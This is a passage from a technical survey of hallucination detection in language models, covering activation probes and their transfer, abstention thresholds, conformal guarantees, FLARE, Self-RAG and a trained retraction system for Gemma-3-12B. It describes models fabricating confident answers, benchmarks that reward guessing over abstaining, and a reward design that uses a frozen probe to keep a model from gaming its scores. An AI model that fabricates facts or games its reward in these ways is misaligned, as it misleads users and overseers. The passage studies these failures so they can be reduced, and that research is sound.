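Obeso and colleagues found that their probes also worked on text from other models. When they ran one model's answers through a second model and applied the second model's probe, the AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the second model's own answers. The probe had access only to the second model's activations, so it must have used information that model extracted from the text, rather than signs of uncertainty in the activations of the model that wrote it.

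If a commercial model's activations are inaccessible, researchers can still monitor it by running its text through an open model. *Grounding Probes* (2026) does this with probes trained on RAGTruth, a collection of answers written from supplied documents. On a different collection, HaluEval, the AUC was between 0.84 and 0.94 for question answering, depending on which model read the text, but only 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries.

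Probes transfer less well to a different kind of text. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on short trivia answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, tested this much more widely by training over 2,000 probes. They scored each probe by discarding the answers it rated most doubtful and measuring how much the quality of the remaining answers improved. A perfect ranking scores 1, chance scores 0, and a negative score is worse than chance. The table gives results on Llama-3.1-8B for the most robust probe, which reads the middle layers.

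| What the probe trained on | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, from the same task and different ones | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One dataset from a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| No training (the model's probability for its whole answer) | 0.57 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the untrained measure did better than the probe when the probe was used on an unfamiliar dataset. On long answers, the probe's advantage almost disappeared. The scoring method partly explains this. When a language model, instead of an automatic measure of factual consistency, judged the quality of the long answers, the three probe scores were 0.33, 0.14 and 0.08.

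Stacey and colleagues also ran the probes that Obeso and colleagues had released, and found that they performed close to chance on two sets of news summaries and one set of long medical answers. The test put the probes at a disadvantage because it treated each answer as a single entity and included summaries, which the probes' developers do not claim to cover. The probes' good result on HealthBench is compatible with this one, because the HealthBench test used the same labelling procedure as the training data and similar long, factual answers.

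Probes seem to fail on new text because the pattern they learned no longer matches, even though the activations still contain useful information. Stacey and colleagues found that a probe trained on the new dataset could still do well. The detector in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) uses the difference between the average activations for factual and hallucinated text. This difference separated matched pairs of prepared examples with an AUC of 0.94, but the AUC was 0.48, no better than guessing, on text the model had generated itself. The same difference computed on generated text pointed in an almost unrelated direction.

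Other recent tests found poor transfer. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained probes for Qwen3 models on two sets of questions and tested them on a third. Neither its own method nor an ordinary linear probe transferred reliably. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) trained classifiers on individual neurons across six subject areas and five models, and found that the neurons associated with hallucination differed between subjects.

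Some results are more encouraging. The detector in *FLaG* kept most of its accuracy on unfamiliar question sets, including ones with a different answer format, though its developers ran the evaluation themselves. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) reports reasonable performance on long factual answers after training on short ones. In *HACK* (2025), probes lost less than 5% when only the style of the prompt changed, a much smaller change than a new task.

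A developer should train a probe on text like the system's own and test it on text it hasn't seen. They should choose the threshold with the same care, since *HalluScan* (2026) found that thresholds transfer poorly between subjects with very different fabrication rates.

### A refusal learned in training

Some models have a mechanism that resembles an error interrupt. It relies on internal features for known and unknown names, like those in Gemma 2 2B. In 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When someone asks the model a question, features that lead towards a refusal are active by default. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the refusal and allow an answer. If the name is unfamiliar, the refusal isn't suppressed and the model says that it doesn't know.

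A model can fabricate an answer when its known-entity features activate at the wrong time. For example, it may recognise a researcher's name without having learned which papers she wrote. If the name alone suppresses the refusal, the model makes up a plausible title. In the experiments on Gemma 2 2B, artificially strengthening the "known" feature could induce a hallucination, which fits this account.

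Viewed as an error interrupt, this mechanism has familiarity as its detector and refusal as its action. The detector is weak because it responds to the name in a question rather than the particular fact being asked about. A builder also can't easily adjust the mechanism or rely on every model to have it. For instance, Kazei's Qwen3-1.7B never refused a question about the period before its training cutoff.

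### Internal signals against an external checker

*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) compared internal and external detectors on the same task. ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, answered questions about images and wrote out its reasoning. The detectors had to find unfaithful steps, meaning those that described something not in the image, such as a dog. The table gives the detectors' F1 scores in percent.

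| Detector | F1 on unfaithful steps |
|---|---|
| Trained probe on the 7B model's activations (SAPLMA) | 25.4 |
| Probe trained without labels (HaloScope) | 14.9 |
| Comparison with the nearest stored activations | 8.9 |
| Prompting the 7B model to judge the step | 30.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an external checker | 97.8 |

The gap is large, but 97.8 overstates how good the external checker is. Claude 4 Sonnet supplied the reference labels, so the score measures how closely one Claude model agrees with another. Uppaal and colleagues compared Claude models' counts of unfaithful steps with those of two people, and the correlation was only 0.69 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.66 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

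The internal detectors also had little to learn from. Unfaithful steps were rare, and the training data came only from the first two steps of each answer. A linear probe trained on these early steps lost about 10 points of AUC on later ones. An internal detector can do much better with thousands of labelled answers, which Obeso and colleagues had.

The external checker was also a much stronger model, so the experiment changed two things at once. The 7B model did poorly even when it could look at the image and judge the step directly, which suggests that a weak external checker would do poorly too. Obeso and colleagues found a similar limit when they asked the two Llama models whether sentences in their own answers contained hallucinations. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, and training the models for the task barely helped.

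For order 4471, the fabricated delivery window is easier for a strong checker to detect than for a probe. The checker can read the supplier's one-sentence email and see that it contains no delivery window, whereas the probe has to infer the lack of support from the model's activations. But the probe can react sooner, while the model is still writing "8 to 10 a.m."

### Errors that the model makes with confidence

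Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that a model's activations mainly show whether it is recalling something it learned, not whether its answer is true. Their example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. That association can help a model when Chicago is the right answer to a question about him, but it can also lead the model to say he was born there, when he was born in Honolulu.

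Cheang and colleagues separated such errors from ordinary guesses by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer. If this changed the token probabilities more than it did on average for correct answers, they classified the error as "associated", meaning that it depended on something the model had learned about the subject. They classified the remaining errors as "unassociated". LLaMA-3-8B answered 12,293 questions and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

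Existing detectors separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93. For associated errors the AUC was only 0.48 to 0.69, so some detectors were no better than guessing. Similarly, when the model was trained to refuse, it learned to refuse 82% of the questions that led to unassociated errors but only 33% of those that led to associated ones.

Associated errors made up 16% of all errors. They accounted for about 29% of errors on subjects with the most visited Wikipedia pages, and about 1% on those with the least visited. A test set full of obscure names could therefore make a detector look better than it would be in ordinary use. These figures come from short sentence completions by small models, so the proportions may differ for long answers and newer models.

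Sampling more answers wouldn't help detect this kind of error if the association is strong enough. Ten answers that all give Chicago as Obama's birthplace have a semantic entropy of zero. The token probability may also be high, and a known-entity feature would probably be active because the model has learned many facts about Obama.

A model can give a confident wrong answer even when the right one is present in its internal states. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) examined open models that had answered factual questions wrongly. In a substantial fraction of cases, they could decode the first token of the correct answer from the middle layers, even though the model went on to output a different one. Their method checks whether the known correct answer stands out from other answers of the same type, but a detector in use doesn't have the correct answer.

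To catch a confident error, the system has to compare the claim with something outside the model. A second model that relies on its own memory may have learned the same association between Obama and Chicago. The checker should therefore receive the record and judge only whether it supports the claim.

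## Setting the threshold for an interrupt

An interrupt needs a rule for when to withhold an answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − c(1 − p)

This is greater than zero, and so better than abstaining, when

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the harm is three times the good, the threshold is 75%, and if it is nine times the good, the threshold is 90%.

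A wrong delivery date for order 4471 might bring in an unloading crew on the wrong day, while a buyer who gets no date can phone the supplier. If the company decides that one wrong date cancels the benefit of nine right ones, the threshold is 90%. The phone call also takes time, so abstaining can carry a penalty too, which lowers the threshold. If a right date earns 1 point, a wrong date loses c points and abstaining loses a points, the threshold is (c − a) / (1 + c). With c = 9 and a = 1, it is 80%.

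### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". This sets c to zero, so the threshold is zero and guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that fabrication survives training partly for this reason. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring if it names a day and none if it abstains, so tuning models for high scores produces models that name a day. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers strictly right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer containing a fabrication.

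OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA. The last two columns show the results of applying the scoring rule to the post's figures.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Points per 100 questions, c = 0 | Points per 100 questions, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 |

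o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but gpt-5-thinking-mini overtakes it with any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini scores below zero at c = 1, because only 46% of the answers it gave were right, so it would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target t in the instructions for each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This is the same rule in reverse, since the penalty makes answering worthwhile only when p exceeds t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 (the preprint misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 0.9. If the target is unstated, whether a cautious model outscores a bold one depends on the penalty. Stating the target lets a single model adapt its answers and do best at every target. Kalai and colleagues want established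 benchmarks to adopt the change, because a few extra hallucination tests would have little influence compared with the many benchmarks that reward guessing.

Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the stated target. An auditor can test this by asking the same questions at several targets and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models have this property, so a builder can't assume that putting "answer only if you are 90% confident" in the prompt will produce a 90% threshold.

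Their argument shows which strategy is best under a given scoring rule, but not how much of a model's fabrication comes from following that strategy. They trace part of the problem to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, their analysis predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if every document is accurate. Santosh Vempala, one of the paper's authors, told IBM's news site, IBM Think, that penalising "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction during pretraining might have undesirable side effects.

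Kalai and colleagues describe a complete system that would never fabricate. It answers from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. An episodic store with a strict gate comes close to this. But adding retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards guessing whenever the search fails. A builder who set the threshold to maximize accuracy over all questions would therefore switch the interrupt off.

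### From a score to a probability

The decision rule needs a probability, and a detector's score usually isn't one, even if it lies between 0 and 1. A score is calibrated when it matches the observed frequency. When a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, for example, it should rain about 30% of the time. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. A builder therefore has to check a finished model's own probabilities too.

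To calibrate a detector, the builder runs the system on questions with known answers and counts how many answers were right at each score level. Suppose 200 answers had fabrication scores between 0.3 and 0.4, and 150 of them were right. A similar answer with a score in that range has about a 75% chance of being right. That is the threshold for c = 3, so the interrupt should fire on higher scores. If the system combines several signals into one score, the builder has to calibrate the combined score in the same way.

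A useful score has to separate right answers from wrong ones, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

### Why a better model makes false alarms worse

The chance that a flagged entity is fabricated depends on how often the model fabricates. In this invented example, an answer contains 40 entities, such as names and dates. The detector catches 80% of the fabricated ones and wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones. The counts are averages per answer.

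| | 10% of entities fabricated | 2% of entities fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated entities | 4 | 0.8 |
| Fabricated entities flagged | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Supported entities | 36 | 39.2 |
| Supported entities flagged | 3.6 | 3.92 |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 14% |

In general, if b is the share of entities that are fabricated, r is the detector's recall and f is its false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

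rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

The same detector therefore becomes more disruptive as the model improves. Fabrications fall by four-fifths, but flags fall only from 6.8 to about 4.6 per answer. The detector raises about six false alarms for each fabrication it catches, instead of one. At this lower rate of fabrication, half the flags would be right only if the false-alarm rate fell from 10% to about 1.6% with no loss of recall.

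A flagged entity has a 53% chance of being correct in the first column and an 86% chance in the second. With c = 3, the system should therefore withhold the entity in the first case and state it in the second.

The example assumes that the detector works equally well on both models, which may be too optimistic. When Obeso and colleagues tested each model's answers with the other models' probes, all the probes did better on text from smaller models than from larger ones. They suggest that a large model may state true facts that a smaller monitoring model doesn't know. The errors that remain in a better model may also be harder to detect, if more of them are the confident kind that Cheang and colleagues described. Replacing the model is therefore a reason to set the threshold again, even if the new model is more accurate.

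### A trial of stopping and abstaining

Obeso and colleagues tested this kind of interrupt on SimpleQA. They used the probe with adapters, trained with the penalty for changing the model's output. A program checked each token's score and, as soon as one passed the threshold, stopped the answer and replaced it with an abstention such as "I don't know".

With a threshold of 0.5, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Multiplying the two rates gives the number of right answers per 100 questions asked, and the remaining attempts are wrong answers. The table shows both numbers for all five models in the trial.

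| Model | Right, no interrupt | Right, with interrupt | Wrong, no interrupt | Wrong, with interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2 | 9.6 | 54.9 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.5 | 2.9 | 24.0 | 4.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4 | 2.1 | 54.4 | 7.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.4 | 1.3 | 75.0 | 9.9 |

The interrupt removed 80–87% of the wrong answers and 46–71% of the right ones. Whether this improves the score depends on c, the points deducted for a wrong answer. For Llama-3.3-70B, the interrupt removed 45.4 wrong answers and 11.6 right ones, so at this threshold it scores better than answering freely if c is above about 0.26. But only about half of the remaining answers were right, so abstaining on every question scores better still if c is above about 1.02. A stricter threshold would make the remaining answers more accurate but leave fewer of them.

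SimpleQA is also unusually favourable to interrupts, because most of the answers were wrong. The figures for Llama-3.3-70B imply that the interrupt stopped 83% of wrong answers and 55% of right ones. If those rates held for a system that was right 90% of the time, the interrupt would stop about 8 wrong answers and 49 right ones in every 100. The rates would probably differ on easier questions, but a threshold chosen on SimpleQA is a poor starting point for a system with a good store.

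### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods choose the threshold from a set of labelled examples, so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit on average. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Yadkori et al., 2024) applies this to the choice between answering and abstaining. The system samples several responses and uses their similarity as a confidence score. It answers if the score reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise. The method works with a small set of examples, but people have to label them by hand.

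*Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) restates the method formally. Each calibration question has a loss of 1 if the system answers and the answer doesn't match the reference, and 0 if it is right or abstains. Raising λ can only turn answers into abstentions, so it never increases the loss. For n calibration questions and an error limit α, conformal risk control takes the lowest λ for which

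(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 100 questions and a limit of 5%, the calibration set may contain at most four wrong answers. Five would be exactly 5%, but the formula adds one to the count to allow for the question the system hasn't seen yet.

The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions asked. Huang distinguishes this rate from the error rate among the answers given, which equals the share of all questions answered wrongly divided by coverage. If a system answers 20% of questions and answers 5% of all questions wrongly, a quarter of its answers are wrong. In the SimpleQA trial, the interrupted Llama-3.3-70B answered 9.5% of all questions wrongly, which would satisfy a 10% limit, but half of its answers were wrong. Users who see a system abstain often may well assume that its answers are safe, so a builder should report both rates.

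### Conformal factuality

Refusing a whole answer because of one doubtful claim discards the rest of the answer too. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split a draft into claims, give each a confidence score, remove those below a threshold and combine the remaining claims.

Suppose a calibration draft has four claims with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the third is false. The threshold has to be just above 0.6 to remove the false claim, which also removes the true claim at 0.4. The method finds the lowest safe threshold for each calibration draft and sorts these thresholds. With 99 drafts and an error limit of 10%, it uses the 90th smallest. A new draft filtered at that threshold should have at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims.

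This guarantee is stricter than requiring 90% of the claims to be true, but a system can easily satisfy it by saying very little, since an empty answer contains no false claims. Conformal abstention can likewise meet its guarantee when the scores are no better than random, by abstaining on most questions. Huang therefore recommends measuring how much information remains as well as how much of it is correct.

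Filtering claims one at a time can also break an argument. If the system removes "The supplier moved delivery to 28 October" but keeps "The unloading crew therefore needs a new date", the text no longer explains why the crew needs one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to reasoning by requiring the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

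### When the guarantee fails

Both guarantees require the calibration questions and the new ones to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change their statistical properties. Both are also averages, so they don't promise the same error rate for every kind of question. An invented example shows how these limits matter. In the calibration set, 90% of questions are about routine deliveries, with an error rate of 2%, and 10% are about disputed contracts, with an error rate of 32%. The overall rate is

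0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%

The system meets the 5% limit on wrong answers overall while getting almost a third of the questions about disputes wrong. If disputes later make up half of all questions, the overall rate rises to 17%, even though the model, the detector and the threshold haven't changed. A new supplier with a different writing style, an update to the model, or a change in how the store writes its records could have a similar effect.

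A builder can set a separate threshold for each kind of question that has enough labelled examples, and recalibrate on recent questions when the mix changes. If the reference answers used as labels come from a store that contains a wrong date, the guarantee limits disagreement with the store rather than factual error.

### Token, claim or whole answer

A token threshold can act fastest, but a long answer gives it many chances to fire by mistake. If a detector has a 10% false-alarm rate for each entity and its mistakes are independent, an answer with 40 supported entities will trigger at least one false alarm 98.5% of the time. To stop only 10% of such answers, the false-alarm rate per entity must be about 0.26%. Mistakes within one answer are probably related, which would make false alarms affect fewer answers. Even so, a threshold that is acceptable for underlining a doubtful name can cause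 far too many false alarms when used to stop the whole answer.

With a claim threshold, the program holds back each sentence until a checker has processed it. If the model takes half a second to write a sentence and the checker takes one second, the reader waits a second and a half for the first sentence, and the checker then falls behind unless it can work on several sentences at once. Searching for new evidence takes much longer. When Obeso and colleagues had Claude check the entities in long answers by web search, each answer took about 45 seconds and cost about $0.70. They did this to label data, but a live system that did the same might have a similar delay.

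Thresholds for whole answers are the simplest to calibrate, because each calibration question needs only one label. However, the reader sees nothing until the answer is complete, which may be acceptable for a one-sentence reply about a delivery date. In a long report, a single weak claim can block the rest. Thresholds for individual claims can let every claim through even when the answer as a whole has a substantial chance of containing an error. If ten independent claims are each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%.

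Claim thresholds also let the builder use different values of c within one answer. The delivery date for order 4471 might need a 95% chance of being right, because the crew booking depends on it, while 75% could be enough for the name of the person who signed the email.

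## Acting on an interrupt: retrieve, correct, retract or abstain

Suppose the model is telling the buyer that order 4471 will arrive "on 21 October between 8 and 10 a.m." The supplier's email gives the date but no time, and the detector's score for the time crosses the threshold. The system now has to decide what to do with "between 8 and 10 a.m."

### The possible actions

| Action | What happens to the delivery time | When it fits | Main cost |
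|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rewrite | The system looks for a message about delivery times, and the model writes the sentence again | The first search may have missed a record | A search and another run of the model |
| Return to an earlier point | The program deletes everything after "21 October", and the model continues from there | The reader hasn't seen the text yet | Discarded work, and a delay before text appears |
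| Correct | The model says that delivery is in the afternoon | A record contradicts the claim | A wrong correction adds a second fabrication |
| Retract | The model says it has no source for the time it gave | The reader has already seen the claim | The reader has to read the false claim and then its withdrawal |
| Abstain on one claim | The model gives the date and says that the email doesn't mention a time | The reader needs to know about the gap | The question remains partly unanswered |
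| Hand over to a person | A purchasing clerk phones the supplier | A mistake would be expensive and no record settles the matter | Staff time and a longer wait |

The system also needs the option of leaving the claim alone, because some interrupts are false alarms.

If the buyer asked only for the date, the system should delete the time. If the buyer asked when the crew should be ready, the system should search again and, if it finds nothing, say that the email gives no time. Retracting a claim requires only a reason to doubt it, but correcting it also requires the right answer.

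### FLARE

An early method for searching in the middle of an answer is FLARE, short for "forward-looking active retrieval", which Jiang, Xu and colleagues introduced in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023). A long answer often needs facts that the question doesn't mention, so one search at the start may not be enough. FLARE works one sentence at a time:

1. The model drafts the next sentence without any retrieved documents.
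2. A program checks the probability of each token in the draft. If every token reaches a threshold θ, the program keeps the sentence.
3. Otherwise, the program turns the draft into a query. It either removes the low-probability tokens or has a second model write a question about them.
4. The program retrieves documents with this query and places them before the user's question, and the model writes the sentence again.
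5. The process repeats until the answer is complete.

With θ at 0 the system never searches, and with θ at 1 it searches for every sentence.

The third step keeps an error in the draft from misdirecting the search. In an example from the paper, the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. A search for the whole sentence might find pages about the wrong university, but the question "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" leaves out the wrong name.

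Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE on text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model. On questions that required two linked facts, the model got 28.2% right without retrieval, 39.4% with a single search and 51.0% with FLARE. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about common knowledge, a single search lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%. The gain shrank when FLARE searched for more than half of the sentences, apparently because unnecessary documents interfered with the model's answers. FLARE did not significantly improve results on two other datasets, one of short conversational replies and one of open-ended explanations.

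FLARE is limited as an error interrupt because it relies on token probability, which hardly separated right answers from wrong ones in Kazei's tests. It also accepts the rewritten sentence without checking it. It has no way to abstain, so the model writes a sentence even if the search finds nothing useful.

### Self-RAG

*Self-RAG* (2023) trains the model to make these decisions itself by writing special tokens, added to its vocabulary, alongside its answer. The model uses one type to mark whether to retrieve, another to mark whether a retrieved passage is relevant, and a third to mark whether the passage supports the statement fully, partially or not at all. It uses a fourth to rate how useful the response is.

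A separate critic model first inserts these tokens into the training examples. According to *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026), the main model then learns from more than 150,000 such examples and no longer needs the critic. For each query, the system retrieves up to ten passages, processes them in parallel, and uses the model's own critique to choose each segment from the possible continuations.

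The support token is closer to what episodic grounding needs than FLARE's probabilities are, because the model produces it by comparing a statement with a passage. But the same model writes and grades the statement, so it can repeat its mistake when grading. Developers who can only access a model through a commercial service also usually can't add such tokens.

### What later comparisons found

Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, compared 35 ways of deciding when to retrieve. They tested each one on Llama 3.1 8B, with 500 questions from each of six datasets. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the correct answer. In the entropy method, the model answers once without documents, and the system searches if the highest token entropy in that answer suggests that the model lacks the information to answer correctly.

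| Dataset | Never search | Always search once | FLARE | Entropy method | Questions on which the entropy method searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 45.0 | 50.6 | 73 |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 23.8 | 31.2 | 100 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 65.0 | 22 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 42.4 | 37.6 | 95 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 37.2 | 41.4 | 99 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 100 |

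FLARE did worse than a single search on four of the six datasets, although it searched between 1.4 and 4.1 times per question on average. FLARE was designed for long answers, so the short answers in these tests don't suit it. The entropy method also had the advantage of a classifier trained on questions from each dataset.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that simple uncertainty measures often match complicated pipelines with a fraction of the computation. That is true, but on four of the datasets the entropy method searched almost every time, so it was nearly the same as always searching. It made a real difference on TriviaQA, where the model already knew many of the answers and retrieved text lowered its accuracy.

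Several of the more complicated methods were also poor at detecting what the model knew. DRAGIN, a successor to FLARE that ignores common words when measuring uncertainty, was among the most accurate methods on several datasets. However, its decisions to search barely correlated with whether the model could answer unaided, so its accuracy probably came from what it retrieved rather than from when it searched.

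Always searching can also be more accurate than searching selectively. In *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?* (2025), a system that always searched had an F1 score of 0.552, while one that searched only when sampled answers disagreed scored 0.524. The first system made almost twice as many searches.

*Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that FLARE and DRAGIN can react only after uncertainty appears, and that the user then waits while the model rewrites. *Evolve* (2026) avoids this delay by retrieving everything before the model begins its answer. A system with an episodic store should likewise search the store for the user's question before answering, because the model has no other access to the private facts there. Searching during the answer is then useful mainly in long reports, where the model may need new information halfway through.

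Such a system shouldn't rely on uncertainty alone to start that second search. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), standard uncertainty measures may fail to rise when the retrieved evidence conflicts with the answer. For example, the model could confidently write "28 October" when the date in the email in its context is "21 October".

### Going back

Sometimes an error comes too early in a sentence for the model to fix it by changing the words that follow. Suppose the model writes "The carrier, Nordfracht, will", and no record names a carrier. The sentence will be about an invented company whatever words come next. Huang notes that to change an entity it has already introduced, the model may have to undo the earlier text or retrieve a new passage.

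To go back, the program deletes the text from "The carrier" onwards and runs the model again from that point. A model that always picks the most probable token will write "Nordfracht" again from the same input, so the program also has to change something before the second attempt. It could block that name, add a new record to the context, or tell the model that no carrier is known.

Blocking the name is the riskiest of these because the model may invent another one. Returning to an earlier point works only on text the reader hasn't seen, so the system has to hold back at least a sentence or two.

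Huang adds that comparisons should give each method the same budget of tokens or time. A method that can revisit its errors has more chances to get the answer right than one that writes straight through, and some of its advantage may come from those extra attempts.

### Correcting without outside information

Several early methods asked a model to review its answer and improve it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that this did not improve reasoning without outside feedback. It recommends comparing such methods with self-consistency, in which the model answers several times and the most common answer is chosen, because both use extra computation. Outside feedback did help in other studies the paper cites, where models corrected code much better when they saw the result of running it, and corrected answers better with search engines or calculators.

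A later paper, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), argues that models struggle mainly to locate a mistake. If so, an interrupt could help a model correct itself just by pointing to the doubtful words.

That is plausible for a slip in arithmetic, since the model can redo the calculation from the numbers it already has. But when the model is missing a fact, such as a delivery time, knowing that its answer is wrong doesn't reveal the right one. *Features as Rewards* contains a large test of this difference. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, took about 1.14 million entities fabricated by Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model. They flagged each one to the model as a possible error and asked it to maintain, correct or retract the claim.

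The model maintained 39% of the fabrications, tried to correct 48% and retracted 13%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with web search, graded the results. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, and 73% failed to address it, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right part of the claim. So when the error had been located but the model had no outside evidence, it was more likely to succeed at withdrawing a false claim than at replacing it with a true one.

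Outside evidence doesn't help if the model fails to notice it. In *MedBench v5*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) disrupted clinical cases by omitting evidence, delaying it or planting a contradiction, such as a positive hepatitis B result in a case whose other markers were negative. These changes made current models worse at detecting contradictions, updating diagnoses and correcting themselves, though the models' final answers could still look well grounded in the evidence. An interrupt should therefore show the model the conflicting record next to the claim, instead of relying on the model to find the conflict in a long context.

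### Training a model to respond to interrupts

The Goodfire researchers built a complete interrupt around Gemma-3-12B and trained the model to respond to it. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a long answer to a question from the same collection that Obeso and colleagues used.
2. The pair of probes mentioned earlier locates each entity and estimates whether it is fabricated.
3. When the estimate reaches 0.7, the system opens a separate context. It tells the model that a grader has flagged the entity in a student's answer, and asks it to maintain, correct or retract the claim.
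4. If the model corrects or retracts the claim, the system adds its reply to the original answer, directly after the flagged words. The model then continues writing from there.

The replies typically begin "...actually, let me check that" and run on from the sentence they interrupt.

For training, two more probes scored the replies, one for corrections and one for retractions. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, which makes it harder for the model in training to learn to raise its scores without improving its replies. The researchers limited the reward for retractions, which are easier than corrections, and aimed for three corrections to every two retractions. Scoring the replies with probes cost about $3,800 in computing time over the first 300 training steps. The researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost at least $344,000.

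After training, the system can sample 32 replies to each flag. It then chooses the most common action among them and uses the reward probe to select the best reply of that type. The table shows average counts per answer, calculated from the paper's full results for three runs on 999 test questions.

| Set-up | Fabrications in the answer | Resolved by the replies, net | Remaining | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
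| Original model, no interrupt | 17.5 | – | 17.5 | – |
| Original model, replies placed in the answer | 13.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model, replies kept outside the answer | 15.8 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model, one reply placed in the answer | 9.7 | 2.1 | 7.6 | 57% |
| Trained model, best of 32 replies placed in the answer | 9.6 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 58% |

The paper divides the 58% into three parts. Training alone accounts for 10 points, because the trained model fabricated less even without replies in its answers. Placing the replies in the answer reduced fabrication in the text by another 35 points. The remaining 13 points came from errors that the replies fixed or retracted.

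Sampling 32 replies per flag instead of one added only about one point for the trained model. With about six flags per answer and around 180 tokens per reply, it uses some 36,000 tokens per answer instead of about 1,100. Sampling helped the original model much more. The share of caught fabrications that it fixed or properly retracted rose from 17% with one reply to 34% when the probes chose from 256. When Gemma itself rated the 256 replies, the share was only 22%, so its activations were a better guide to reply quality than its written ratings.

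Fine-tuning on graded examples without reinforcement learning was less effective. It reduced fabrications by 39% in a single run when replies were placed in the answer.

### How a retracted claim counts

A proper retraction counts the same as a correction in the main score. Suppose the model writes that the European Commission blocked Siemens' purchase of Alstom's rail signalling business in 2005, then says it isn't aware of a blocked purchase that year and advises the reader to check. The Commission actually blocked the merger in 2019. The reader learns that the claim is doubtful but not what happened, and the score still counts one fewer fabrication.

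This is reasonable if the aim is to prevent confabulation, because the answer now marks the claim as unsupported. But the false claim is still in the answer. If only fixes counted, the reduction would be about 47% instead of 58%.

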